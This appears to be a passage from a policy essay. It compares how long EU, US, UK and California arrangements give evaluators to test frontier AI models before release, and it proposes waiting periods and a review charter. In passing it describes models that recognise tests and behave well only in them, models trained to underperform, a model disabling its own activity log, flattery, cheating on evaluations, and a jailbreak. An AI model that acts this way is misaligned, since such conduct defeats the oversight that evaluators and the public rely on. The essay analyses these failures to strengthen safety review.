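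The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Its capacity is more doubtful. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit that small could hardly repeat four weeks of tests on every major model, so it will probably have to rely heavily on what developers send it.

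The office also needs to hear about problems in time. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning that its model was involved. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. He may not have known about every private report, but his complaint suggests that the deadline was not enough to keep European politicians informed.

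Before August the Commission had to negotiate for access. Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic about the model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

### Up to 30 days in the United States

American pre-release testing began as a voluntary arrangement. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to the government's testing centre, now called CAISI, since 2024. Other leading developers joined later.

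President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, led by security and finance officials. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave them 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

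The order counts the review period of up to 30 days back from the model's release to partners. PPC Land describes it as counted back from public release, which may come later.

A developer could give the government a model only two days before its partners receive it, and this would still count as "up to 30 days", though it would be 18 working days short of the European figure. The full 30 days would give government testers 20 to 22 working days, depending on where the weekends fall. The longest access under the American order is therefore about as long as the shortest period the European code considers adequate for most tests.

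Access for 30 days does not guarantee 30 days of testing either. The order doesn't require a minimum number of tests or make release depend on the results. It also focuses on hacking, so the government could use all 30 days without examining whether the model deceives its users or helps people make biological weapons.

The figure of 30 days came out of a negotiation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty looks more like a compromise between those numbers than an estimate of how long the work takes.

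A classified test may also miss changes that a developer makes later. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any trigger for review, secret or published, should serve only as a first screen. Regulators would also look for important changes made after a model's main training, which can give it new abilities with little extra computing power.

### The June withdrawal and the delay to GPT-5.6

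Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration cut off access to two models without using the new framework, which officials had not yet written. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. The Commerce Department's order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), and the models were available again on 1 July.

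The government apparently acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says Amazon reported the jailbreak, and criticises the withdrawal as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions a disagreement over whether there was a serious flaw.

Unplanned interventions can be justified. A monitoring committee can call an emergency meeting over an unforeseen danger, and it would make little sense to leave a dangerous model online because no rule mentioned its fault. But a committee's charter sets out the conditions for an extra meeting and who will attend, whereas Anthropic had no published rule on what would trigger a withdrawal, how long it could last, or what result would end it.

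The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, and the Commerce Department required a licence for the two models themselves. Harvard Law Review doubts that the rules the department relied on cover such a requirement. Lawfare points out that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. If a court agreed, the government would need a different law to require a licence again.

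Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts both cases and argues that the system is voluntary in name only.

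That argument is fairly convincing. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's two best models offline, and it waited 12 days for permission. It did so even though it was formally free to refuse the request and the order rules out using its framework to create a compulsory licence. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can decide in secret which models the public may use and which organisations get them first.

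The delay to GPT-5.6 gave the government 12 more days, but the public record does not show how it used them. Officials may have run more tests, checked the list of partners or argued among themselves. The power to delay a launch improves a safety review only if someone uses the extra time to learn something about the model.

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the final version has a minimum testing time, or whether a developer must wait for tests to finish.

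The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. The government could then react quickly, and the developer could challenge a restriction that lasted too long. The James Madison Institute, by contrast, expects a future administration to use any compulsory checkpoint as a political weapon. It prefers that developers voluntarily give CAISI a few weeks of access to models that have important new abilities.

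### What the British institute gets

Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing models before release than most government bodies, but it works by agreement with developers. The developers decide when its testers can start, and they can launch a model before the testing is finished.

Public information about how much time the British institute gets to test models is patchy. In joint reports in late 2024 on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American institutes described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Later disclosures are more exact. For example, the British institute had 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

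Three working days is less than a sixth of the European figure, and Anthropic has signed the European code. The company may still have complied, because the code allows shorter periods where they are adequate and Anthropic also had other testers. The Commission could not enforce the rules until six months later, but in a case like this the AI Office could now ask a developer to explain why the testers had enough time.

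The American framework might help explain why Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. RUSI describes the 30 days as an exclusive preview for the American government before any other partner. If so, British testers could start only after it ended, and a developer eager to launch might leave them little or no time. Conner's question about foreign governments therefore matters to Britain. While the framework remains secret, it's hard to tell whether it affected Anthropic's decision.

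### California's three-month reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Every three months, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

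A developer cannot postpone this report by moving a launch, and the report covers internal deployment, which tests just before release can miss.

But a company can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it informs the office. The summaries are confidential, and the law sets no minimum time for the tests they are based on. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for a company of this size, but SB 53 does not let the state delay a launch because testing was too short.

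SB 53 also requires developers to publish, by launch day, a report that summarises their risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by stating that none took part. The public still gets a report, which the European code does not guarantee because it allows developers to withhold theirs from the public in some cases.

### What happens when time runs out

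| Arrangement | What starts the clock | Who can stop it | If testing is unfinished | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer's trigger points, a planned release, or six months since the last report | The developer; the AI Office can withdraw a model from the EU market | The developer should postpone the release | The code, and sometimes a summary of the report |
| US framework | The developer gives the government a covered model | Formally the developer; in practice the government has delayed one launch and forced a withdrawal | No published rule | The executive order, but not the framework |
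| UK institute | The developer gives it access | The developer | The launch can go ahead | What the institute and developers choose to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Three months, or another schedule the developer proposes; a launch for the public report | Nobody can stop the reporting duty; the developer decides on the launch | The launch can go ahead | The launch report and safety framework, but not the three-month summaries |

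Of these arrangements, only the EU code has a published rule that unfinished testing should delay a release, and even then the developer decides when testing is finished. The AI Office can intervene afterwards, but only for the European market. A company that wanted to launch quickly could release a model in the United States first while the European assessment continued.

Nobody can withdraw a model after its developer has published the weights, because users can keep their own copies. Testing before release therefore matters most for these open models, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves them out. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The European code covers open models that carry systemic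 risk, but the developers of Kimi K3 and Qwen have not signed it.

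## Should reviewers control their own timing?

Under most government arrangements, the developer still decides when a safety review is finished. Reviewers could decide instead. Alternatively, the two sides could agree on a timetable beforehand and let reviewers ask for more time, much as in a drug trial, or the law could require a minimum period. The best choice for AI is probably an agreed timetable with a legal minimum, because a developer could too easily rewrite the timetable if there were no minimum, and a minimum alone is too crude.

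### Letting the developer decide

A developer knows when a checkpoint will be ready, which tests its staff have already run and how long a repair will take. It also suffers from lawsuits and lost customers if it releases a dangerous model. It can abandon a bad model without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Waiting can do harm too. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the summary of a talk by two Netflix employees, describes the harm from blocking all software releases after a failure. Bugs remain, security patches are delayed, and a backlog of changes goes live at once when the block ends. AI developers face a similar problem whenever the next version contains a fix for the current one.

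*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only a model's public release may increase the risk of an AI takeover. The company's staff can still use the model to build a more capable one, while outside researchers and officials fall further behind and have less chance to notice what is coming. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and tentatively concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. This is a good objection to reviews that begin just before launch, but it is much weaker against a review that begins before the company's own staff start using the model.

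The main problem with leaving the dates to developers is that other people bear much of the harm. Suppose another week of testing has a 1% chance of preventing $5 billion of damage, and the delay costs the developer $20 million. The expected benefit is $50 million, so the week is worth the money. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it expects to save just $5 million by waiting, so it launches. Mowshowitz makes the same point about lawsuits in general, which he thinks are vital but not enough on their own because the incentives are misaligned.

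Competition adds to the pressure on AI companies to shorten their own reviews. Anthropic's chief executive recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors, but his company adopted a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. It also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company that keeps its best model out of its own research therefore gives up a lot of progress, and it loses more if its rivals don't wait.

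### Letting reviewers decide

Reviewers know better than anyone whether they have finished. If a test gives a strange result on the last day, they can see that it needs repeating. An external evaluator also gains nothing from an earlier launch. Apollo might have been able to assess Claude Opus 4.6 if it had set the date itself.

But reviewers have biases too. If they approve a model that later does serious damage, the mistake will be public, but if they delay a useful model for two months, most of the people who would have benefited won't know to complain. Reviewers who want to protect their reputations will therefore tend to ask for more time than they need. Longer reviews can also bring evaluation companies more money and influence. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next invitation is instead tempted to approve too quickly. These pressures probably won't cancel out.

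Testing also has no natural end, because testers can always think of another experiment and no number of experiments proves that a model is safe. A reviewer with an unlimited right to keep testing could block a release indefinitely without finding a fault. Monitoring committees in drug trials don't have this power.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a way to give reviewers influence without letting any single reviewer pick dates. Several independent risk assessors would have employee-like access to each company and estimate the risk from its work over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company over the limit would have to slow down or add protections.

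The project considers this the best system if governments can run it well, because it rewards a company for becoming safer and not merely for waiting. But the project expects companies to press the assessors to report low risks, and thinks an institution that can resist this pressure is hard to build. It also warns that a malicious government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A limit that applies equally to every company is harder to abuse in this way.

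### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

If the developer and its reviewers settle the timetable before anyone has tested the model, neither side knows which dates will work in its favor. The developer can also plan its launch around the review, and the reviewers can hire people and build tests in advance. A right to call for an extra look lets reviewers respond to surprises. In drug trials this right does little harm, because a committee that adds looks under a spending function barely changes the risk of a false positive.

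AI developers have already made some decisions in advance. Before the final tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI's staff and leaders agreed to launch an earlier version if the tests turned up anything alarming. They could have agreed on a minimum testing time at the same time.

Review timetables are hard to enforce on AI developers. A drug company that ignores its own schedule must later explain this to a regulator, which can refuse to approve the drug. An AI developer that does the same can usually still launch. It can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, or stop inviting an evaluator. Publishing the timetable beforehand would give a developer some reason to follow it, because a breach would be embarrassing, but a company that expects to lose its lead may accept the embarrassment.

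A right to extra looks also needs limits. Without them, reviewers could use the threat of an extension to win concessions on other issues, and the developer would have no date to plan around. Requiring a written reason and allowing only one extension would prevent most of these problems while leaving time to follow up a surprising result.

### Setting a minimum by law

A legal minimum deals with competition better than any voluntary arrangement. A company that waits four weeks when its rivals don't loses four weeks of its lead, but if every company waits, they stay in roughly the same order. Amodei wants legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. He also says that a federal law should set a minimum that American states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.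 Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with him on both points.

That last condition matters because companies can easily treat a minimum as a maximum. If reviewers ask for a fifth week, the developer can reply that it has already given them the four the law requires. But it has a reason to consider the request if it can still be sued for a fault that they would probably have found in the fifth week.

A minimum testing period guarantees only time, so a developer could comply while giving testers slow access, an early checkpoint or no view of the model's reasoning. A national law also leaves out foreign competitors, although a large market such as the United States or the EU can require compliance from companies that sell there.

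Frequent small releases are harder to handle. If a company updates its model every two weeks and each update needs 20 working days of review, two updates will always be waiting, and either may contain an urgent fix. The company might then combine many changes into one large release, which is harder to test. But if the law exempts small updates, a company can divide a large change into small ones. For example, ten updates that each make a model 5% better at some task make it 63% better in total.

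Regulators can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review, so that small changes add up. Every update would still need a short set of automated tests, because even a small one can do harm. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users, a problem that can arise without any new dangerous ability. The FDA notes in its 2024 draft that some drug companies use a single monitoring committee for a whole development programme with several trials. AI reviewers who follow one developer's models from version to version would similarly have less to learn each time.

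### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

A monitoring committee limits how often it checks a drug trial's results because each check gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective. In a short test of an AI model, the usual error is that testers stop before a fault appears, and the developer launches a harmful model that seems safe. Testing for longer cannot make this error more likely, provided the testers keep the old results and count every failure. It may produce more false alarms, but testers can usually investigate those. The statistical reason for limiting checks in a drug trial therefore does not justify limiting how long an AI model is tested.

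Some simple arithmetic shows how much a short test can miss. If a model fails in a particular way with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, p is 0.001. The last column of this table gives the highest failure rate compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a test with no failures.

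| Runs | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 failure | Failure rate still possible after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 170 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |

If a model fails about once in every 1,000 runs, testers who do 500 runs will more likely miss the failure than find it. Yet if customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

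Real tests are often weaker than the formula suggests, because runs are rarely independent. For example, the model might always fail in one situation out of every 1,000 and never in the others. If evaluators choose 30 situations at random and run each one 100 times, they have only a 3% chance of finding the fault, despite doing 3,000 runs. Testing 3,000 random situations once each would raise that chance to about 95%.

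Evaluators must also be able to recognise failures. If their scoring program detects only half of them, 3,000 runs give a 78% chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 fault, and evaluators need about 6,000 runs to get back to 95%. METR had this problem with o3, as each of its two methods for detecting cheating missed cases that the other found.

Repeated looks do become dangerous if a developer keeps retraining and retesting a model until it passes. A model with the 1-in-1,000 fault has a 61% chance of passing a 500-run test. If retraining doesn't remove the fault, the model's chance of passing at least once rises to 85% after two attempts and 94% after three. This closely resembles the problem that spending functions solve in drug trials. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing every attempt, using new test questions each time and requiring more runs after a failure.

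Clinical trials and pre-launch AI testing also differ in who is at risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that clinical trials, like crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, suit products that mainly endanger the person who uses them. An AI model can endanger the public before its release, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

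In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) similarly expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them. Internal use is more like a clinical trial than release testing is, because people may already be exposed to harm while the evidence is coming in. Somebody independent should therefore review the results during that time.

### What automation can and cannot speed up

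More computing power can shorten some tests. If each run takes eight hours, 3,000 runs take 20 days when an evaluator can do 50 at once, and just over three days with 300 at once. Other AI models can score the results, search long records for suspicious behaviour and write variations on a test question.

Expert probing is slower. A biologist who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon has to read its answers, judge whether the advice would work in a laboratory, and think of another approach if the model refuses. AI can suggest approaches, but the evaluator still needs an expert who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only looks dangerous.

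Studies with people can have a minimum length. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions, it asked participants about their views again a week later. Hiring ten times as many participants would have made the result more precise, but it would not have shortened the wait. For slower effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, developers can start studies on earlier models and continue them after release.

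Retraining a model to repair a fault can introduce new ones, so testers then have to repeat much of their work. A schedule with time for one round of tests is therefore adequate only if those tests find nothing important.

According to miclchen, AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, states that 20 working days are often necessary for substantially new systems, the same figure as in the European code. Twenty working days is therefore a reasonable starting point, though the two documents may agree only because one borrowed from the other.

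### When the model behaves differently under test

The arithmetic above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is false if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Suppose such a model would fail once in 1,000 ordinary runs but recognises 90% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is one in 10,000, so 3,000 runs have only a 26% chance of producing a failure. Evaluators would need about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

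If the model recognises every test, it never fails in testing, so no number of runs will reveal the fault. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that a future system that could take over the world might be able to appear safe, so its testers would see no reason to hold it back.

A company might also deliberately train its model to do badly on a test if poor results would let it avoid restrictions. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The auditors could train the model further on the relevant tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and use automated tools to search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

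Extra time helps in these cases only if evaluators use it to do something different, such as reading the model's reasoning or, if they are embedded in the company, watching the model do real work there.

### Short trials and planned pauses

Drug regulators know that a review can be too late to matter. In its 2024 draft, the FDA says the case for a monitoring committee is well established in long trials but less clear in short ones. If patients join quickly and follow-up is brief, the trial may be over before the committee can act, so convening one may be "impractical and of little value".

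When a trial is short but the sponsor still considers a committee critical for safety, the FDA suggests two solutions. The sponsor can build in pauses, for instance before raising the dose, so that the committee has time to review what happened at the lower dose. Or the sponsor can appoint an independent monitor who can work faster than a committee.

Most AI releases resemble short trials. A committee that meets once in the two weeks before launch is likely to see incomplete results after managers have almost made their decision. Developers could copy the planned pauses by treating wider access as a higher dose, stopping for a review before the model goes from the safety team to the whole company, before outside partners get access, and before public release. At each review, the reviewers would have evidence from the previous stage. An embedded evaluator could do the independent monitor's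 job, since someone who already knows the company's systems doesn't need a week to get started.

Pauses for review must be in the plan from the beginning. Otherwise, reviewers have to ask a company to interrupt a launch after it has booked computing power and announced a date.

### Anna Wang's fixed wait before internal use

Anna Wang (2026) proposes a mandatory waiting period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, published on 11 November. A company could use a new checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90. She expects longer waits to become necessary because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together, when a task takes a long time, or when a model remembers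 earlier work.

The review period starts when the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The auditor can therefore confirm later that the developer deployed the version it tested, without keeping a copy that someone might steal.

The company may continue training during the wait. Wang considered blocking training too, but decided that this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods while training was paused, so the next model might improve by more. Under her rule, a company that files a new checkpoint every week can still give its staff a new model every week, though each model will be at least ten days old.

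The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Models below a fixed level of ability are exempt, so that the rule doesn't burden harmless ones. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty.

Wang also makes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can release that one checkpoint early, but only for responding to that incident. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or cancel the permission. The exception is sensible because it is narrow and a second body checks it afterwards. A company could still exaggerate an emergency, but it would have to convince the auditor.

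Wang leaves open the final length of the wait, the size of the penalty, and the deadline for confirming an emergency permission. Somebody must also decide what "substantially more capable" means. If the developer makes the first judgement, it may not discover that a model is covered until employees have used it for a week. Safety testing needs a definition too, since a company could describe a good deal of useful research as testing.

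A developer could complete a waiting period with alarming test results, or with half of its tests unfinished, so somebody would still need the authority to keep the model out of use. A waiting period of ten calendar days also includes only six to eight working days, which is enough for automated tests but probably not for designing new ones.

Wang's idea builds on a stricter proposal from the AI Futures Project, which would allow companies to use AI in their research only if they had finished training it perhaps nine months earlier. That rule is meant to slow AI progress, while Wang's is mainly meant to allow time for tests. This difference matters when judging how well a wait works. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's version of the wait in the project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence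 (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

For the timing of safety reviews, this is closer to an advantage, though Gould and Bostock regard it as a weakness because Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. If the forecast is roughly right, a company can give its testers two weeks with every new model and delay a very distant goal by about a month. The result depends on one speculative forecasting model, but it makes it harder to believe that a short wait would be ruinous.

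On the same forum, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that limiting the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable would be about as good as a waiting rule, or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. Such a limit slows development but doesn't reserve time for testing a particular model.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would bar companies from using unreleased models in their own research. The public would then see what the companies have, which would address the worry about secret progress. But the rule would give a developer another reason to hurry its launch, because its researchers could not use the new model until its release. Reviewers would therefore need a guaranteed minimum period for testing even more than they do now.

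### An illustrative timing charter

The illustrative charter below covers a single release. No developer has adopted it, and its numbers are a starting point for negotiation. The developer, its external evaluators and an independent auditor would sign it before the model finished training.

1. The developer freezes one checkpoint, together with the safeguards it plans to release, and files the hash with the auditor. Day 1 is the first working day on which the evaluators can actually run that version, so slow access doesn't use up their time.
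2. The evaluators get at least 20 working days. For the first 10, the developer's staff may use the model only for safety testing. The evaluators then report their first findings, and wider internal use can begin unless they have found a fault that the charter lists as serious. Nobody outside the company may use the model, except to test it, until the 20 days are over.
3. A material change restarts the clock. The charter defines this beforehand as training that adds abilities, access to powerful new tools, or the removal of a safeguard. After a smaller change, such as training the model to refuse more dangerous requests, the evaluators repeat a selection of tests over three days. The auditor settles disagreements about which kind of change it is.
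4. The evaluators can extend the review once, by up to 10 working days. They must name the result they want to follow up or the test they could not finish, and say what evidence would settle the matter. The developer cannot refuse the extension, and the evaluators cannot renew it.
5. On launch day the developer publishes the dates of the hash, the first access, any restart or extension, and the end of testing. It also lists unfinished tests. If it launches against the evaluators' advice, it explains why.

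Suppose that on day 12 the evaluators find that the model sometimes switches off the log of its own activity. The developer retrains it and supplies a new checkpoint after eight more working days, so the review period starts again. Near the end of the second period, an expert finds a possible way around a safeguard, and the evaluators use their extension. The model can't be released until 50 working days, or ten weeks, after the first checkpoint arrived.

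Ten weeks would use up most of a three-month lead over a competitor. Few developers are likely to sign such a charter unless the law holds their rivals to at least the same minimum.
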